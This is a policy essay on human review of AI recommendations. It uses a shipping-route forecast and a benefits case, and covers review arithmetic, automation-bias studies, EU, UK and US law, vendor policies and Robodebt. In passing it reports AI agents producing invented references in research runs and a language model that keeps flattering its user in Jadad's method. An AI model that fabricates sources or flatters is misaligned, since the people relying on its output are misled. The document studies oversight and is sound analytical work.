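| Facts the system lacks | An hour or two to call people | The evidence behind the forecast | Spotting which reports are doubtful | To hold the order until she has an answer |
| A check on costs and priorities | Minutes if the form lists them, days if not | Contracts, fuel prices, the board's limit on danger | Reworking the threshold | To correct a figure or send it back to the board |
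| Refusal of unlawful or unwise advice | Enough to ask a lawyer or a captain | Safety rules, details of the route | Noticing a problem that the form leaves out | To stop the plan without a penalty |

None of these jobs requires her to forecast better than the system.

### How review can lower accuracy

Suppose a system makes 100 choices between two options and gets 90 right. A reviewer corrects half of the ten errors but also overturns 10% of the 90 correct recommendations, so she adds five right answers and removes nine. The company ends up with 86 right answers, four fewer than it would have had without her, although she can point to five mistakes she caught.

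If the system's accuracy is a, and the reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and overturns a share o of its correct advice, then:

accuracy after review = a + c(1 − a) − oa

Review raises accuracy only if c/o is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the system's accuracy, c is the share of its errors the reviewer catches, and o is the share of its correct advice she overturns. The ratio c/o must exceed 9 for a system that is right 90% of the time, about 2.3 at 70% accuracy, and 49 at 98%. If a reviewer catches half the errors of the 98% system, review lowers accuracy once she overturns more than about 1% of its correct advice.

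Accuracy counts all errors equally, but the shipping company's errors differ in cost. A missed closure wastes $6 million, because the company pays $10 million instead of $4 million, while a needless diversion wastes $2 million. Suppose the five errors the manager corrects are all missed closures, and the nine good recommendations she overturns become needless diversions. She saves the company $30 million and wastes $18 million, a net gain of $12 million even though accuracy fell. If she instead corrects five needless diversions and causes nine missed closures, the company loses $44 million. A company should therefore tell its reviewers which error costs more, and judge their work by the money they save or lose as well as by their accuracy.

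### Experiments on people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread of results within a group. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The second figure was −0.27 when the task was to choose between fixed options. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the shipping company's manager does.

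People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One experiment used the same set-up for several tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. For pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore the machine, but they didn't test this explanation.

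Those experiments mostly predate today's language models, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was similar. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second comparison uses only 171 results because few of the experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage. Some of the data may be wrong, but a large overall error is less likely because the results agree with the earlier analysis, which used almost entirely different studies.

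Neither average predicts how a particular office will do, because results varied enormously between experiments. The comparison with "the better of the two" also relies on hindsight, since a company has to know in advance whether its system or its staff are better. In tasks like the bird pictures, the person and the AI look at the same material, whereas a manager on the phone with a port agent can get information that the AI doesn't have.

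The results still suggest how to divide the work. The best AI forecasters now do about as well as professional forecasters, so they probably beat most shipping managers, and the company can check this in its own trial. If the system does beat the manager, she should leave the 30% forecast unchanged unless she has a fact to add. She should spend her time on the costs, contracts and crews, which she knows better than the system. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task, though this was only a correlation. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that divided tasks in advance, and their average gain wasn't statistically significant.

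### Following bad advice and refusing good advice

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias can lead people to follow incorrect advice or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Approving recommendations one by one can't catch the second kind of error. If the system doesn't flag pirates on the longer route, the manager has no warning to accept or reject, so somebody has to look for the danger separately.

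The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, rejecting a system's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the system is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

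*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured how readily 9,000 adults in nine countries changed their answers after receiving advice. Each participant looked at a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether it was friendly or hostile. A supposed teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, then usually recommended an answer, and the participant could change theirs. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

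After receiving AI advice, people with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of switching their answer, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make staff trust it more without making them better at judging it. But the study didn't assign people to different levels of background, so some other difference between them may explain the pattern. It also counted all switches, including those that were correct because the advice was right.

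Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for skill at the task and other differences. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but the description had almost no effect on the public. This suggests that some reviewers will use a system's test record if they can see it. But the cadets were volunteers who differed from the public in many ways, so the study can't show that their training caused the difference.

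The same study probably overstates how often people rejected correct advice. It reports that cadets did so in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. But the 516 trials counted for the cadets roughly equal the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

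*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) comes closer to everyday professional work. Medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, then reconsidered with advice from an AI. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their judgement to match the AI's. These changes corrected 29 mistakes but replaced 38 correct judgements with wrong ones. The net result depends on how often the advice was wrong, so a more accurate AI might have produced a gain. Time pressure didn't change how often experts gave up a correct judgement, which stayed at about 7% of assessments, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

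Professionals doing their own jobs may resist bad advice better than these studies suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with little stake in the task. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their real work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

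The shipping company's manager could still become less alert for two reasons. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A better system would therefore get less scrutiny, even though its reviewer needs to catch more errors for each piece of good advice overturned. Language models also give fluent explanations, which Okumura notes make their advice seem more credible. None of these experiments tested professionals who had to approve a language model's advice on something like a shipping route, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

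Reviewers can also accept only the advice that fits their existing views. Scott Alexander noticed this temptation in himself when two systems gave low odds for the AI treaty he favoured. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects more serious examples from American courts. In several places, judges frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

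Suppose the shipping company's manager dislikes the longer route because her director complains about fuel bills. She approves every "usual route" recommendation at once and questions every "reroute". She may correct some needless diversions, saving $2 million each time, but she will never catch a missed closure, which costs $6 million.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms and argues, among other objections, that most evidence shows people can't do what the policies ask. Police in London, for example, judged a facial-recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Giving people the power to overrule a system doesn't help if they usually overrule it in the wrong cases.

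Second, he argues that the rules make faulty systems easier to adopt. Officials who wouldn't let a system act alone may accept it because a person will check each decision. If the check doesn't work, the public gets the same errors with less scrutiny of the system. The blame also shifts from the leaders who chose the system to a frontline employee with little power over it. At the shipping company, that employee would be a manager who receives eighty proposals a day and whose name is on every approval.

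Wisconsin's supreme court, for example, let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because it found that the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green argues that if judges may use the scores only for sentences they would have reached anyway, they have no reason to use them.

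Green opposes letting algorithms make government decisions alone. He proposes that an agency first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. A company could copy the first step by testing its reviewers along with its system. Its board would compare the accuracy and cost of the system alone, the staff alone and the two together before choosing whether the staff or the system should make the final decision.

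This would improve the choice of system, but it can't replace every check on individual cases, because the board can't know in May that the June naval report will be false. Green also acknowledges that staff at a child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scored families for risk. His evidence is strongest against the assumption that any reviewer will improve any system, and weaker against using a reviewer who has a defined job and independent information.

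### Evidence for well-placed checkpoints

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), human checkpoints were part of a design that reduced serious errors. AI agents carried out social-science studies, from choosing a question to writing the paper. In one version, the agents worked without interruption. In the other, a person had to approve the question, the method and the decision to publish, and fixed code handled the data and statistics. Independent experts found critical failures, such as invented references, in 72 of 100 runs of the first version and 16 of 100 runs of the second.

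That comparison changed two things at once, so the researchers ran 80 more studies to separate them.

| | No human approval | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes the code for data and statistics | 70% failed | 45% failed |
| Fixed code | 35% failed | 20% failed |

Failures fell with human approval in both rows, from 21 in 40 runs to 13 in 40 overall. This is encouraging, but each row's figures come from only 20 runs, so the drop could be luck. Fixed code reduced failures by at least as much as human checks, which supports letting ordinary software calculate the shipping company's threshold.

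The final human reviewer could also refuse to publish a weak study. The shipping manager has no such neutral option, because if she rejects the longer route, she must either use the usual one or pay for ships to wait. Her refusals can therefore do more damage than a researcher's.

The order of the checks may matter too. Zhu and colleagues had a person approve the question and the method before seeing the final results. The shipping company can similarly settle the definition of a closure and the cost figures before anyone sees the day's forecast. Otherwise, a manager who wants the usual route could see the 30% forecast and lower the loss from $10 million to $8 million, presenting the change as a correction.

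### Comparing review procedures

Companies can improve review in several ways, but researchers have tested only some of them. Chappidi and colleagues note that many proposals for dividing roles between people and language models include no comparison with alternatives.

| Procedure | Evidence with AI advice |
|---|---|
| Record one's own estimate first | Tested, reduces over-reliance |
| Show reasons | Tested, mixed results |
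| Show the system's confidence, such as a range | Tested, no significant effect on average |
| Mix in test cases with known errors | Proposed here by analogy with quality checks |
| Add a second reviewer | Proposed here from arithmetic |
| Assign a critic | Proposed, with one uncontrolled trial |
| Limit the time | Deadlines tested, minimum times only proposed |

The manager could write down her own estimate, such as "15%, usual route", before opening the form. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research in which people over-relied on AI less often if they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. This helps only partly, because participants in the aircraft and pathology studies also gave their own answers first, and some still switched to wrong ones. She should also withhold her estimate from the system until it has given its recommendation.

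The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed results. The 2026 analysis found larger gains over people working alone when the AI explained itself, but didn't establish that the explanations caused them. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. These findings probably differ because, as *Trusting the Tool* argues, explanations help when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. A reviewer can easily check a reason such as "Two minelayers left port on 31 May, according to this notice", which makes it more useful than a page of argument about regional tensions.

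Somebody could test a reviewer by altering old forms, for example by entering the $2 million cost of rerouting as $0.2 million, and mixing them with real ones. The test should also include old forms with correct advice, because otherwise the reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting every form. If she catches 10 of 20 planted errors, her true rate is probably between 27% and 73%, so a small test can identify a reviewer who catches almost nothing but can't show which of two competent reviewers is better. The person running the test must make sure that no altered form reaches a captain.

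In the earlier example, one reviewer lowered the system's accuracy from 90% to 86%. Suppose two reviewers like this work separately, and the company overturns the advice only if both object. If their mistakes are independent, they correct 25% of the errors and overturn 1% of the correct advice, and accuracy rises to 91.6%. If either can overturn the advice alone, accuracy falls to 80.4%. The gain from requiring both to object disappears if they always make the same mistakes, so the second reviewer shouldn't see the first's answer. For dangers to the crew, the company may still want one objection to be enough, because a needless delay is far less serious than a death.

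A company can assign a critic to argue against each expensive recommendation, so that dissent is part of someone's job rather than a sign of disloyalty. *Making LLMs Reliable When It Matters Most* (Jadad, 2025) describes a more elaborate method in which a person and a language model challenge each other, and the session ends if the model keeps flattering the user after three warnings. Jadad was the only human participant, judged the results himself and had no control group, so the method still needs to be tested.

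In the pathology study, time pressure appeared to make errors worse. Limiting the number of cases a manager reviews would be more useful than setting a minimum review time, since she can leave the form open without reading it. Eighty proposals at ten minutes each would take more than 13 hours, so one person can't review them all properly in a day. The company could let routine changes go through under rules the board has approved, and save the manager's time for recommendations that depend on a doubtful report or an unusual cost.

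### Signs of nominal review

**Near-total approval** is the easiest sign of weak review to measure. Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time and its reviewer catches half its errors. She should refuse at least 5% of its proposals, so the chance of her approving 100 in a row is less than 1%. But a reviewer of a system that is right 99% of the time should approve nearly everything. The company therefore needs to compare her approval rate with the system's tested error rate, or plant errors and count how many she catches.

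Some official guidance treats decisions as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Green objects that pushing people to disagree more won't make their disagreements better. He argues that if a system needs frequent correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it. A quota of refusals at the shipping company would have the same problem, because the manager could meet it by overturning good advice.

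The time spent on each case shows whether the reviewer could have read it. If a form takes three minutes to read and a manager usually approves it eight seconds after opening it, she probably hasn't read it. Before accusing her, staff should check for innocent explanations, such as an earlier meeting where she discussed the proposal. Forty approvals in the last ten minutes of a shift are harder to explain.

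Missing reasons are another sign that a reviewer may not be checking the model's recommendations. "Agreed" could apply to any proposal, while "port agent confirms that two naval vessels left at 06:00" shows that she checked something. Well-written reasons prove little, however, because she could have asked a language model to write them. An auditor could pick a few recent approvals and ask her to explain them in person.

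**Penalties for dissent** can be informal. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a two-page report and a director's signature, busy staff will approve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI's wrong suggestions less often when corrections took extra effort. The company could require the same short note for either choice. It should also avoid targets for how often staff accept the system's advice, and judge a refusal by what the manager knew when she made it. An auditor can find out whether people feel free to refuse by asking the last few people who refused what happened to them afterwards.

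## Who is responsible for the decision

When a decision turns out badly even though the reviewer did her job well, the rules that apply depend largely on whom the decision was about. Suppose the shipping company's system recommends that the operations manager send the June sailings by the longer route. A public agency's system estimates a 70% chance that a household under-reported its income, and recommends that a case handler stop its payments. In both cases, a person approves the recommendation. In the European Union, special rules on AI and automated decisions apply to the recommendation about the household, but almost none apply to the one about the ships, even though a wrong decision there could cost the company $10 million.

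### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets its strictest requirements for systems with uses it classes as high-risk. The list of high-risk uses reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

The agency can't avoid these duties by letting a case handler make the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, classifies a system as high-risk if it recommends to a case handler whether someone should get unemployment benefit. A system that only flags applications for possible fraud is also high-risk, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment. But a tool that summarises medical reports is exempt if the case handler has to review the relevant information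 in the reports before deciding.

The list doesn't cover the June sailings. Its infrastructure section includes road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not merchant shipping. The company could still come under the Act if it used the system to assign sailors to voyages according to their behaviour or personal traits, which would be a high-risk use in employment.

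According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58*, the difference exists because people who receive benefits usually depend on them and are in a weak position against the authority. The factory waiting for the shipping company's parts can negotiate a contract, buy insurance or sue. The crews have less power, but older law gives them some protection. Under the international convention on safety at sea, a shipping company may not stop a captain from making a decision he judges necessary to save lives. He can therefore refuse a dangerous route even if the system recommended it and the manager approved it.

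### Forecasts that fall outside the Act

General disaster forecasts are outside the high-risk class, even when many lives depend on them. In the Commission's examples, a system that models how wildfires might spread isn't high-risk if it has no link to sending out firefighters. It becomes high-risk if it also gives clear recommendations on where to send them. A third system, which interprets weather data to help place firefighters before a probable fire, is exempt if analysts and the commander evaluate and confirm its assessment.

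The boundary is hard to apply. A supplier could describe nearly the same product as "preparatory intelligence" or as a recommendation, and commanders in a hurry might follow either. The European Commission says that a system predicting imbalances in an electricity grid wouldn't be high-risk, though it accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability. Yet it treats a system that predicts sewage overflows into drinking water as a safety component. The distinction seems to depend on how directly an error leads to harm, and people will often disagree about that.

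Policy advice can also affect far more people than a decision about one household. A system that advises ministers to cut a benefit for a million households probably isn't high-risk, because it doesn't evaluate anyone's eligibility. There is a good argument for leaving it out of that category, because ministers have to defend the cut in public and parliament can reject it. But nobody has to test the system first, and members of parliament may never learn that the estimate behind the cut came from an AI system.

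These examples aren't final, because the European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) for comment. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports in *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The final version won't bind the courts, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains, but national regulators will probably follow it.

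### What the agency will have to do, and when

The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias (Article 14, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). The agency, as deployer, must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it (Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*). As a public body, it must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before it starts using the system.

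*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, for instance, but can't stop an agency from giving one case handler eighty households a day.

None of these duties applied in late 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. A public authority that already uses a system before 2 December 2027 has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly.

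The Omnibus also weakened one of the few duties that apply to the shipping company. The Act originally required every company using AI to ensure that its staff understood it well enough. Now the company only has to take measures to support their understanding, which is much easier.

The Act exempts systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private firm runs them (European Commission's *Scope and objectives*). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* justifies this by the special character of defence policy, which is subject to public international law. Software that recommends a target to an artillery officer is therefore exempt, even though the Act classes software that recommends stopping a household's benefit as high-risk. International law restricts what the officer may attack, but it doesn't give outsiders a way to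 inspect the software.

### When a score counts as a decision

A household that loses its payments before the AI Act's duties start can turn to the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

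The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's highest court, the CJEU. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a poor assessment of her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

The court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, an inadequate score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The judges also wanted consumers to be able to get an explanation of the score. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have had to give one, and the bank couldn't have because it didn't have the information.

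A forecast about a person can therefore legally count as a decision, even if the company that produced it never proposed an action. Suppose the benefits agency buys its 70% figure from a supplier and case handlers stop payments in nearly every case above 60%. The supplier is probably making automated decisions, which the GDPR forbids unless one of the exceptions applies. If the agency runs its own system, the judgment applies less clearly, because there is no second organisation withholding the explanation. The household's stronger argument would then be that the case handler's approval was nominal.

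A careful case handler should approve almost everything that a very accurate system recommends. But the test under the SCHUFA judgment is how heavily she relies on the score, whether or not relying on it is wise. Her agency may therefore have to meet the rules for automated decisions because its system is accurate.

Article 22 doesn't apply to the June sailings, because the forecast is about a strait and not a person.

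### Britain and the United States

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 of the GDPR, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions solely by automated means if they tell the person affected, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, so they would often protect a household on disability benefit. British courts can take the SCHUFA judgment into account but don't have to follow it.

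British public bodies also have an older duty, unrelated to data, to use their own discretion when parliament gives them a choice. If an official always follows the system's recommendation, a court can cancel her decision for breaching this duty, even if the recommendation was right.

In the United States, the main AI rules for federal agencies come from a 2025 memorandum by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, as quoted in Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. Because the definition requires only "a" principal basis, it can cover a recommendation even when the official also reads the file.

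Agencies must train the people who oversee such a system and must offer affected people a remedy or an appeal. They must also publish a list of their AI uses every year, with any waivers and the reasons for them (Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*). If an agency can't reduce the risks properly, OMB requires it to stop using the system.

The American test is wider than the European one in that it covers effects on safety, so a federal agency that relied on a system to route rescue ships would probably come under it. But it is narrower in whom it binds, because it excludes private companies and state governments. States run much of the American benefits system, so a household could lose its unemployment payments because of a state's AI system without any protection from the memorandum.

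| Rule | What brings a system under it | Stopping the household's payments | Rerouting the June sailings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A listed use, even if a person decides | High-risk, with duties from December 2027 or later | Not high-risk |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision about a person made solely by machine, or a score on which others rely heavily | Applies if approval is nominal or an outside score decides most cases | Doesn't apply |
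| UK data law | No meaningful human involvement in a significant decision about a person | Applies if approval is nominal | Doesn't apply |
| US memorandum | A principal basis for a decision that affects rights or safety | Applies if a federal agency decides | Doesn't apply to a private company |

### Directors who rely on advice

The shipping company's directors still owe duties under company law to the company, not to its customers. These duties concern how the directors reached a decision more than whether it worked, and courts rarely second-guess an honest, informed business decision. If the directors kept the ships on the usual route after a forecast of a 20% chance that the strait would close, and it then closed, the closure isn't evidence of a breach.

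The decision has to be informed. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the supreme court of Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, found a board grossly negligent in agreeing to sell its company. The directors had decided at a two-hour meeting, after hearing a twenty-minute presentation and without seeing a written study of the price. A board that approved a $2 million diversion on an AI model's one-word recommendation, "reroute," would be similarly uninformed, although the sum is much smaller.

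Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from any other person whom they reasonably believe to be an expert and whom the company chose with reasonable care. An AI system is none of these. A director would probably be protected if he relied on a report in which the operations manager had checked the 30% forecast and explained the costs. He would have a much weaker claim to protection if he had asked a chatbot himself.

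Even reliance on human experts has limits. In the Australian case *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the directors of the Centro property group had relied on managers and outside accountants when they approved accounts that listed more than a billion dollars of short-term debt as long-term. The judge held that the directors should have read the accounts and noticed the error, because they knew about the debts. By the same reasoning, a director who knows that the factory has stocked up on parts can't excuse himself by pointing to a form that still lists the loss as $10 million.

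Directors must also set up a way to learn about the company's most serious dangers. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. For a shipping company, the equivalent danger is to its crews. A forecasting system could help the board meet this duty, but it would also leave a record of every warning that the board ignored.

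No court appears to have decided whether directors may rely on an AI system's advice. In the nearest well-known ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The case was a small claim and doesn't bind other courts, but a company that blamed its forecasting system for a wrong route would probably lose too.

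### Banks' rules on models

Banks had detailed guidance on relying on models long before language models existed. The current American version is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other regulators to replace guidance from 2011. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

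Its most useful idea for other companies is "effective challenge", which means that the people who question a model need enough expertise to find its faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. At the shipping company, a junior planner might have the expertise but not the standing. The director has the standing but isn't independent, having bought the system. The guidance also calls for banks to validate models they buy from suppliers, even if the supplier keeps the code and data secret.

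But the guidance excludes generative AI, including language models, and AI agents, because both are new and changing fast. It also excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation. If a bank used the shipping company's arrangement, in which a language model estimates 30% and a spreadsheet compares it with 25%, the guidance would cover neither part, though it would cover an older statistical model that estimated a borrower's chance of defaulting. The Federal Reserve still expects a bank's general risk management to cover the excluded tools. The regulators also plan to ask the public for information on generative AI and agents, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

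### What the supplier's contract leaves to the customer

Suppliers usually settle in the contract who bears the loss from bad advice. In software contracts, they commonly decline to guarantee that the output is accurate and cap their liability at a year's fees. If the shipping company pays $100,000 a year for its system, it would recover less than 2% of the $6 million that a missed closure wastes, even if it proved that the supplier was at fault.

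A large customer can sometimes negotiate better terms. The shipping company could ask for a remedy for something the supplier controls, such as a refund if the supplier changes the model without notice. The company is unlikely to get a promise that the forecasts will be right, and a supplier that offered one would have to charge for the risk.

The developers of the underlying models also set rules. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. These areas include essential government services, credit, housing and employment, so an agency that let the system stop payments by itself would break this rule. The policies also require OpenAI's approval for national security or intelligence work.

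Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy requires a qualified professional to review advice in fields such as law, health care and insurance, and requires customers to disclose that they use AI. These requirements apply when the output goes to consumers, not when one business supplies another. Anthropic can also relax some general restrictions for selected government agencies, for example to let them analyze foreign intelligence.

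Neither company's policy defines how much review is enough. A case handler who approved each proposal in a few seconds might satisfy the wording. The developer can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, but it may never learn of the violation. The household can't enforce a contract it isn't a party to.

### Anthropic and the US defence department

A dispute in 2026 tested whether a developer can keep such limits when its customer is a government. The American military was already using Anthropic's model Claude on its classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The defence department wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses.

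In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company couldn't in good conscience agree. He argued that current models weren't reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, and that the law hadn't caught up with AI's ability to assemble scattered data into a picture of a person's life. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

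Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. But he said it wouldn't let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. On this view, Congress and the courts set the limits, and a supplier that adds limits of its own could leave soldiers without a tool they rely on.

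The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department that night. OpenAI accepted lawful use as the general standard but said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Anthropic sued in March, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law while it considered the case. Neither of these early rulings settled how far a supplier may restrict what a government does with its product.

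Both sides said they didn't want the two disputed uses, so they disagreed mainly about who had the authority to rule them out. Each has a reasonable case. A supplier knows its model's weaknesses better than the customer does and can ordinarily refuse to sell for a purpose it considers unsafe. But nobody elected Anthropic, and officials can't plan an operation around a permission a company might withdraw. A clear limit agreed before the contract starts would cause less trouble than one the supplier interprets case by case.

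Neither limit would have affected most decision support. Under Anthropic's terms, the military could still use Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, as long as people made the decisions to attack. Under either side's terms, the military would therefore decide how carefully an officer reviews each proposal. The dispute also shows that an ordinary buyer can lose access to a system for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

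### How Australia lost track of responsibility

Australia's Robodebt scheme is one of the best-documented cases of a government harming people through automated decisions, though it predates current AI and used only simple arithmetic. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to claim that hundreds of thousands of people had been overpaid benefits.

The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, but benefits depended on what the person earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The system would treat that A$13,000 as undeclared income and raise a debt against her.

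Before Robodebt, staff often checked such mismatches with employers. Under the scheme, the person had to prove that the debt was wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The government stopped using income averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019. In 2021, a federal judge approved a settlement after finding that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

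A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law, but that the proposal sent to the cabinet left out the warning. It also found that Scott Morrison, then the minister responsible for social services, had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask the obvious question of why the warning had gone. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

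So many people shared responsibility that each could blame someone else. One department ran the scheme and another was responsible for the law behind it. Ministers relied on officials who were pressing on with a policy the ministers wanted. Tribunal members repeatedly decided that particular debts had no legal basis, but the department didn't appeal, so those decisions stayed unpublished and the scheme continued. Individual households, who had the least power of anyone involved, had to find the error themselves.

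The commission recommended that people affected by automated decisions get a plain-language explanation and a clear way to seek review, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms. The EU's AI Act might not have covered Robodebt, because it excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The GDPR's test would have been more useful, since it applies to simple arithmetic as well as AI. If an agency checks only its AI systems, it could miss more serious harm caused by a spreadsheet.

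### The record to keep

After a disputed decision, people need to be able to work out who knew what. The shipping company and the benefits agency can record the same seven items. The company's entry for 1 June might look like the one below, since the manager's best choice that day was to wait one night for the two governments' talks. In the agency's invented case, the case handler rejects the advice.

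| Item | Shipping company, 1 June | Benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Saved articles, including the report of naval movements, and the costs approved in May | Tax and payment records, with the dates they cover |
| Model version | The supplier's version number, settings and instructions | The same |
| Forecast | 30% chance of a closure starting before 1 July, with all ten runs | 70% chance that the household under-reported its income |
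| Advice | Send all June sailings by the longer route | Stop payments |
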